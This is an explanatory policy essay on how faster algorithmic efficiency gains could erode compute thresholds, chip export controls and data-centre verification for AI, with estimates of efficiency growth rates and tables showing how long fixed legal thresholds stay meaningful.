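# How Sudden Algorithmic Efficiency Gains Would Undermine Compute-Based AI Governance

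## What is compute-based AI governance, and why does it rest on training being expensive?

Compute-based AI governance means regulating advanced AI through the computing power used to build and run it. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, or the chips that supply it. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a fixed amount of compute. Researchers have also drafted schemes for inspecting large data centres so that states could check whether rivals were keeping to an agreement on AI. All of these measures rest on the premise that training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time, takes so much compute that few can afford it and hardly anyone could hide it. That premise is based on how developers have built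 models since about 2010, and better algorithms could make it false.

### Training, inference and the FLOP

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers by running data through the model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it then learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Researchers track the first stage by pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

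Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make the rate the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one A100 executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

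The rules repeatedly use totals of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The table below converts these into chips and money, using assumptions from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip, with a peak of 990 trillion operations per second, works at 30 percent of that peak and rents for about $5.60 an hour.

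| Training compute | H100 chips needed for a 90-day run | Rent at early-2024 prices | Where the number appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 43 | about $0.5 million | Former US reporting line for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 4,300 | about $52 million | EU line for presumed "systemic risk" |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 43,000 | about $520 million | Former US reporting line for other large models |

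The two US thresholds come from an executive order of October 2023 that President Trump revoked on returning to office. Rental prices have changed since then, but the cost in the last row is still a thousand times that in the first. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, falls between the last two rows. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training it took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly $100 million of rented chips.

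Unlike training, inference may need only a few dozen chips to run a single copy of a model. But a popular model serves millions of people, so most AI compute goes into inference. Amazon's cloud business, for example, put inference at 90 percent of its workload.

### Why compute became the point of control

Capability has tracked compute closely enough for regulators to use compute as a rough guide to capability. Scaling laws, fitted to the results of many training runs, describe how loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could barely do arithmetic, and the skill rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. (Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers.) Even so, the overall relationship was reliable enough for companies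 to invest in larger training runs. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chips improved far more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling every two to two and a half years. The rest of the growth came from buying more chips, which is why frontier models became so expensive to train.

The fullest early case for governing AI through compute is the paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They begin with the three ingredients of an AI model, which are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them for free once they are published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and failed. Chips are physical objects, so two people can't use the same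 one at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else by unplugging it. Officials can count chips and look up their rated speed. They can also find large groups of them, because 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and sit in industrial buildings that need permits and a grid connection.

The chips also come from very few firms. In early 2024 Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for data-centre AI chip design. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced of these chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A government with influence over these companies can therefore affect the whole supply.

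Compute-based governance targets training, even though most of the harm would come from use, because the paper argues that use is too hard to detect. A criminal group that has stolen a model, or downloaded a published one, can run it on so little hardware that no authority could expect to locate every copy. A model that helps to design a pathogen might also do its damage in a handful of queries. Training is the last stage at which a dangerous model requires a large, traceable amount of hardware.

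Sastry and colleagues argue that compute governance works better when a given level of capability takes a lot of compute, when each unit of compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They judged in 2024 that long-run trends were slowly weakening all three conditions. Algorithmic progress directly reduces the compute required, so training also fits in a smaller data centre. Some specialised models never met the conditions. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. The US set a much lower compute threshold for biological models in response to cases like this.

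### Three instruments and the assumption behind each

A compute threshold is a number of training FLOP above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Heim and Koessler defend it as a first filter. A developer can easily calculate the number and estimate it before training begins, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. Models above the threshold then undergo closer tests, and the results, more than the FLOP count, should determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Small firms and university laboratories are exempt because their models stay below the threshold. The filter relies on training being so expensive that any model capable enough to worry about exceeds the threshold. If such a model could be trained with less compute, it would skip the tests that might have revealed its dangers.

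Export controls restrict the supply of chips. The US rules of October 2022, updated a year later, barred the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations and restricted the equipment for making them. The rules identify chips by performance and exempt most consumer products. They were meant to slow a rival's technological and especially military progress by denying it the most advanced compute. Buyers can evade the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad through cloud services or linking weaker ones together, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls provide no means of detecting this. The controls can work despite some leakage only if the compute a rival already owns, makes at home or obtains by evasion is too little to train a frontier model. An efficiency gain would let the rival train more capable models on those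 same chips.

Data-centre monitoring is still mostly a proposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) outlines how two governments that distrust each other might confirm that neither is doing a training run above an agreed size. They would first locate the chips, using either inspectors who count them and install cameras or devices on the chips that report their position. They would then exclude facilities too small for a large run. The remaining sites would keep a ledger of what their chips had done, and verifiers would check it, for example by repeating some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted. A site would pass if the chip time still unaccounted for was too little for a forbidden run.

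Cloud companies already hold billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long, and Ansari rates that source as deployable today. Software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise the work. Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

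Monitoring depends on a forbidden training run being too large to fit in the sites that inspectors ignore or the computing hours they cannot account for. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties. They also warn that a cheat could spread one run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. By the table's figures, a single site with 5,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about eleven weeks. The concern grew in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to matter. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. That is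 fair, but it does little to help a rule meant to cover every frontier model.

### Efficiency gains, steady and sudden

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. The research group Epoch AI uses "software efficiency" in the same sense: better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. To compare runs from different years, researchers speak of effective compute:

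effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

Suppose efficiency is set at 1 in a base year, when a certain model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and methods later become ten times as efficient. A run of 10^25 physical FLOP then yields 10 × 10^25 = 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, and so the same capability. By the table's figures, training the model now takes 4,300 chips instead of 43,000 and costs $52 million instead of $520 million. The run also falls below a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although nobody has broken or evaded a rule.

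Regulators could instead write rules in terms of effective compute, which multiplies the compute used by the efficiency of the training methods. Heim and Koessler agree that it tracks risk better, but it is much harder to measure. Cloud providers have records of the chips and hours used, but the efficiency multiplier depends on methods that developers keep secret, and estimating it requires comparing the capabilities of different models.

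The owner of the 38,700 chips that the job no longer needs might use them with the new method too, and train a model with 10^27 of effective compute. Sastry and colleagues rely on this possibility when they distinguish a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year, from the frontier, which keeps getting more expensive as long as additional compute brings worthwhile gains. If they are right, the leading developers remain large and visible, and regulators lose sight of the others who reproduce last year's best model. The delay before those others catch up gives society some time to prepare defences. How much this helps depends on the danger. In a military rivalry, being ahead may matter most, but a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a stronger model exists elsewhere.

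Owners might instead switch the chips to inference, or they might find no use that covers the chips' cost. A stranded asset is one that loses its value before the end of its expected life because technology, demand or policy has changed. A data centre would be stranded if its owner had borrowed against years of large training runs, efficient algorithms then made those runs unnecessary, and no other work replaced them. The sums at risk have grown quickly. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

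An efficiency shock is a gain in algorithmic efficiency that arrives faster than the rules built on compute can be revised. If efficiency tripled every year, for example, a tenfold gain would take a little over two years. In that time, the European Commission could amend its threshold, export officials could redraw their chip definitions, and inspectors could start visiting smaller sites. These revisions might be late or badly judged, but there would be time to make them. If the same gain came within three months, there would not be. Whether a gain is a shock therefore depends on how quickly the rules can change as well as how quickly the algorithms improve. A regulator who can change a number by decree might keep up with a gain that would undermine a treaty in which every amendment needs the consent of rival states.

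Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to loosen gradually, but the latest figures from OpenAI are less reassuring. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of the company's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so the faster decline is not in itself evidence of an efficiency shock.

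## How fast does AI training become more efficient, and can the gain come in a jump?

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to sixtyfold. The compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in about two years at the lowest rate and in about seven months at the highest. Much of the gap between estimates comes from differences in what researchers measured and how large their training runs were. Progress can also come in a jump. The transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, improved efficiency by about as much as three years of progress at the lowest rate.

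### How researchers measure progress

The simplest method compares two models that perform equally well, one built with an older technique and one with a newer technique. Dividing the older model's training compute by the newer model's gives the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = FLOP with the old method ÷ FLOP with the new method

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models still use. The best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train. A small transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, a gain of about 23-fold. A larger transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly matched a set of older models that together took 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, a gain of about 52-fold. The paper therefore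 puts the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), estimates a yearly rate from more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It fits a scaling law that allows each year's methods to make better use of parameters and data. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain per year. The margin of error runs from five to fourteen months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3× to 1.8×. The data end before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

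In December 2025, Ho and a different group of co-authors published a higher estimate, about sixfold a year, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They measured performance on tests, such as mathematics and programming problems, instead of loss. Few models have taken all the same tests, so the researchers used a statistical model to place every AI model and test on one scale of ability and difficulty. They then estimated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same score. Epoch AI publishes scores on this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

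*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites the widest range of estimates, from 3× to 60× per year. The table below applies three of these rates to the example from the previous section, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP that takes about 43,000 H100 chips.

| Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold gain | H100s needed for the same result after one year | Time until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | about 14,300 | about 10 years |
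| 6× | 15 months | about 7,200 | about 6 years |
| 60× | 7 months | about 720 | under 3 years |

Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Based on the last column, that could be possible in three years or in ten. These estimates assume that the yearly rate stays constant and that new methods help a one-chip run as much as a 43,000-chip run. There is good evidence against the second assumption.

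### Why the estimates differ

A study that measures progress by pretraining loss can miss large gains in test scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining.

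Test scores can also overstate gains in training efficiency. Models like o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each answer takes more inference compute. A researcher who compares only training compute will see a pure efficiency gain, even though the developer has moved some of the compute from training to inference. This shift may still weaken a rule that counts only training FLOP.

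Better training data is another source of disagreement, because it counts as algorithmic efficiency in the sense used here but some experiments hold the data fixed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the whole period, better data produced a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

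If those two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than 2× per year, which is lower than any rate in the table. Patel and Han used only public methods and data, and their tests gave noisy results. They also trained with at most 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. Their result may therefore be right for small models but miss most of what a large developer gains.

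### Gains that appear only in large runs

Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate, which they attribute to Ho's 2024 paper, that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, they removed important innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models became. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

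The researchers then trained models of several sizes to compare transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. When they extrapolated this trend to frontier scale, they could account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Progress for small models had been much slower than the headline number suggested.

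A short calculation shows how a gain can depend on scale. Suppose the old method's loss falls with compute C as a × C^(−α), and the new method's as b × C^(−β), ignoring the part of the loss that no model can remove. To match a new-method run of size C, the old method needs (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α) FLOP. Dividing by C gives the gain:

gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute.

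*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the model works on each word. In the example, the design gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10^25. An exponent β about 11 percent larger than α would produce that pattern, and the gain at 10^23 FLOP would then be about 2.4. A developer using 4,300 H100s for 90 days would thus get four times as much from its chips, while a group using 43 would get 2.4 times as much, so the large developer's lead would grow.

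Sanderson and colleagues call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains in small and large training runs, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only in large ones. They count the transformer and mixture of experts as compute-dependent. Their compute-independent examples include rotary positional embeddings (a better way to encode word order), layer normalisation (which keeps training stable) and FlashAttention (which reduces how often a chip has to fetch data from memory). FlashAttention mainly saves time, so it helps a developer who is short of chips but doesn't lower the FLOP count that a legal threshold uses.

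The researchers tested their categories on nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. Compute-independent advances together gave gains of up to 3.5×. Compute-dependent advances made the smallest models worse and matched the older methods only as the models grew. The experiments were too small to show how large the gains become at the frontier, but they do show that a group with very few chips could adopt a well-known innovation and gain nothing from it.

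The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a weaker version of the H100. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on H100s and performed about as well or worse. Sanderson and colleagues treat the difference as an efficiency gain of roughly 11×, though they caution that the chips differed and that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. Even at the reported figure, a 90-day run would need about 1,300 chips. DeepSeek-V3 used mixture of experts, a design that DeepSeek had enough hardware to benefit from.

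Scale dependence therefore gives regulators some protection against the smallest groups, but much less against a company or state with a few thousand chips, which is enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. If a method delivers most of its gain at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, these larger actors would be the ones to benefit.

Scale dependence also affects the efficiency gains that AI companies report. Davidson supposes that a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of a little over three. But if it had used the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might have matched that model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The gain would then have been 2.5, so part of the reported gain came from the larger run.

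Davidson thinks this bias is small, because he guesses that companies measure progress every few months and their compute changes little in that time. He is asking whether AI research could keep speeding up if a company's stock of chips stayed fixed. Regulators also have to worry about training runs a hundred or a thousand times smaller than a leading company's, and the company's own estimate of progress could be badly wrong for runs that small.

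Scale dependence also affects how suddenly a discovery takes effect. A 20- to 50-fold gain equals roughly three years of progress at 3× per year, but the transformer's full benefit took years to appear because no developer in 2017 had clusters as large as today's. If researchers found an equally large scale-dependent improvement now, several companies could use it at full scale within months.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

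The newest evidence comes from AI companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 base models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that companies use loss to compare progress and agree on safety standards, which a later section discusses.

OpenAI measured log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

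OpenAI tested models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain, writing with Tom Cunningham for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards. This means that the geometric mean probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

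Some of the change may come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published scores may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model could look worse without being worse. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the result, and the token change came too early to explain a break in 2026.

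Before the break, OpenAI's base models hardly improved by this measure for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The company made most of its progress in that time through reinforcement learning and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

According to a forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as the product of two years of research. gw suggests that once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply all the methods it had accumulated and use chips it previously couldn't. On this account, nobody had to discover anything unusual in early 2026. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

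That explanation is convincing, but it should not reassure regulators much, because steady research can still produce a jump in what companies release. Two years of ordinary progress make training 9 times as efficient at 3× per year, or 36 times at 6×. If a company applies all of that gain in one model, regulators have as little time to adjust the rules as they would after a sudden discovery.

It is unknown how much of OpenAI's improvement came from efficiency and how much from larger training runs. The company plotted loss against time, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

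Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Ho's 2024 study, which covered progress up to 2023, had found that added compute contributed more than better algorithms. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, which falls over time as OpenAI's does.

Capability tests suggest somewhat different timing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures and found a speed-up in three. Separate trend lines for ordinary and reasoning models fit the data best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts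 and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Progress on the tests sped up around 2024, while OpenAI's loss began improving faster in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's explanation for the mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output. If so, the loss could break its trend while the capability indices do not. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed research note.

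### Is AI speeding up its own research?

Faster efficiency gains would be easier to explain if AI systems were now doing much of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

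The doubling is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the acceleration ranged from 1.1× to 2.9×, and it fell to 1.4× when the team included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic's public models alone could instead suggest one step up at the model Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on unreleased models. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central argument.

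If capabilities really are improving twice as fast, algorithmic efficiency must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, derives this from the formula for effective compute. Let *a* be the earlier yearly contribution of algorithms and *c* that of added compute, both on a logarithmic scale. Progress used to be *a* + *c* and is now 2*a* + 2*c*. If compute still contributes *c*, algorithms must contribute 2*a* + *c*. That is 2.5 times the old rate if compute had contributed half as much as algorithms, and three times if they had contributed equally. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also arrives at 2.5 to 3 times.

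Those multiples apply to a logarithmic rate, so they act as exponents on the yearly gain. If efficiency had been growing 3× per year, it would now be growing between 16× (3^2.5) and 27× (3^3), and a tenfold gain would take eight to ten months instead of 25. With METR's lower figure of 1.4×, the same calculation gives a yearly gain of 6× to 7×, and a tenfold gain would take a little over a year. This uncertainty in METR's estimate matters a great deal to anyone who needs a year to revise a rule. Both calculations assume that capability scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, which is at best approximately true.

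Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra adds that new ideas get harder to find, and suggests that AI may now be multiplying research labour at Anthropic by about ten. Employees informally reported a multiplier of about twelve.

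Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this gives AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also uses chips for experiments that never become a released model. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips as well. He uses a model in which

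software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A company would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double progress without adding research compute. Doubling both labour and compute would also be enough. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI after accounting for the extra chips.

Anthropic's redactions make it hard to say who is right about the share. Whatever the share is, if experiments limit discovery, as Tadepalli argues, the companies with the most chips will find most of the new methods, and a small group will have to wait until someone publishes or leaks them. Governments might also be able to slow efficiency gains by restricting research compute.

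In a rival account, AI assistance plays little part. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a forum thread that began that year and now covers METR's findings, compares the capability scores of individual companies. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company accelerated once, and the industry's leading edge did not speed up twice. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI.

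This is a serious alternative because it explains two accelerations with one cause. If it is right, Anthropic's pace should level off at the new rate, whereas if AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### A candidate shock: faster matrix multiplication

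In autumn 2026 a mathematical result looked like the kind of discovery that could suddenly cut the computation needed to train AI. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the ordinary way takes about n^3 multiplications, because the answer has n^2 entries and each needs n multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that cuts each matrix into four blocks and combines them with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly, it takes about n^2.81 operations. Later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37.

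In October OpenAI published a faster matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4 (2.25), and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Andreas Maier (2026) describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Outside researchers have since re-proved the October result.

For n = 10,000, n^3 is 10^12 and n^2.25 is 10^9, so the new method would need a thousand times fewer operations if everything else were equal. By the same reckoning, the older exponent of 2.37 already offered a factor of about 330, so OpenAI's result adds only another factor of three on paper. Developers never got the earlier reduction because the methods behind it are impractical.

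An exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger, but it leaves out the constant multiplier, which can be huge in theoretically fast methods. If the new method takes k × n^2.25 operations, it beats n^3 only when n is larger than k^(4/3). With k = 1,000, the two methods break even at n = 10,000. With k = 1,000,000, they break even at n = 100 million, far beyond the dimensions of GPT-3's largest weight matrices, which measured 12,288 by 49,152.

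Moving numbers also takes time. Two matrices with n = 10,000 and their product occupy about 600 megabytes in the 16-bit format common in training. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes per second to or from its memory, so reading the two matrices and writing the answer takes about 0.18 milliseconds. Multiplying them the ordinary way takes about 2 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the multiplication would be only about eleven times as fast. Methods like Strassen's also store intermediate results, which adds to the data the chip must move.

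Precision is another obstacle. Fast methods add and subtract blocks before and after they multiply, and rounding errors build up. The 16-bit format most used in training keeps only two or three significant digits, and some developers now use 8 bits or fewer. A method that needs more digits to stay accurate could lose its speed advantage, because chips run more slowly at higher precision. AI chips also contain circuits built for ordinary multiplication of small blocks, and a new method would have to use these circuits or give up their speed.

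Practical improvements have been much smaller. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AI system AlphaEvolve had made an important multiplication routine 23 percent faster, which shortened the training of the company's Gemini models by 1 percent. The saving was small because the routine was only part of the work.

The 9/4 method would count as an efficiency shock only if it ran faster than existing software on real chips, at the matrix sizes and precision that developers use. The exponent alone is not evidence that it does. The proof of the lower limit makes a future surprise in matrix multiplication less likely. But the proof applies to multiplying arbitrary matrices, and doesn't limit designs that need fewer multiplications, such as mixture of experts.

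## What happens to a legal compute threshold when the same model needs less compute?

Better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs, but a legal threshold stays the same until lawmakers amend it. Increasingly capable models can therefore stay below it. This has already happened in the United States, where most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in both California and New York. Anthropic wants to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Opponents reply that this would burden small firms whose models are harmless.

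### The thresholds in force and proposed

The European Union has the lower of the two main thresholds in force. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer can show otherwise. That total includes all compute used to make the model more capable before release, such as pretraining, generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

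The Commission can itself change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and the AI Act lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons for doing so. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as models above it.

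California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, though the National Law Review notes that some provisions start a year later. The law defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification.

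SB 53 requires every developer of a model that meets its legal definition of "frontier" to publish a basic transparency report on each such model it releases. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (MultiState, 2025). According to a California Assembly committee analysis, any frontier developer must report a safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

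Only the state legislature can change California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though the drafters knew it might become outdated. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that algorithmic breakthroughs could bring riskier models under the threshold, and that a state agency must therefore report annually, starting in 2027, on whether the thresholds need updating.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, the act sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and it takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 went further by also covering models made by distillation (training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one) if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Such a clause covers some cheap models that fall below a FLOP threshold. Illinois has since become the third state with a law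 on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The federal government currently has no compute threshold. The October 2023 executive order, since revoked, told the Secretary of Commerce to update its reporting threshold regularly. An executive order is easier to revise than a statute, but also easier to revoke. Members of Congress outlined two new bills in November 2026, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the prospects for federal legislation within a few months grim, though "far from zero".

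| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | State legislature | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | State legislature | Signed, takes effect January 2027 |
| Federal threshold favoured by Anthropic | 10^25 FLOP | Congress | Proposal |
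| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked |

### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Suppose a certain capability takes C0 FLOP to train today and algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold a year. After t years the same capability takes C0 ÷ g^t. It drops to the threshold T when C0 ÷ g^t = T, and solving for t gives:

t = ln(C0/T) ÷ ln(g)

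The table applies this to three cases, using the range of yearly gains from the previous section. The first column of results is for a model that needs ten times as much compute as the current American threshold.

| Yearly gain | 10^27 FLOP model, threshold 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP model, threshold 10^26 | 10^27 FLOP model, threshold 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 4.2 years |
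| 6× | 1.3 years | 0.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 0.3 years | 1.1 years |
| Any of these, after a tenfold jump | at once | at once | 0.6 to 2.1 years |

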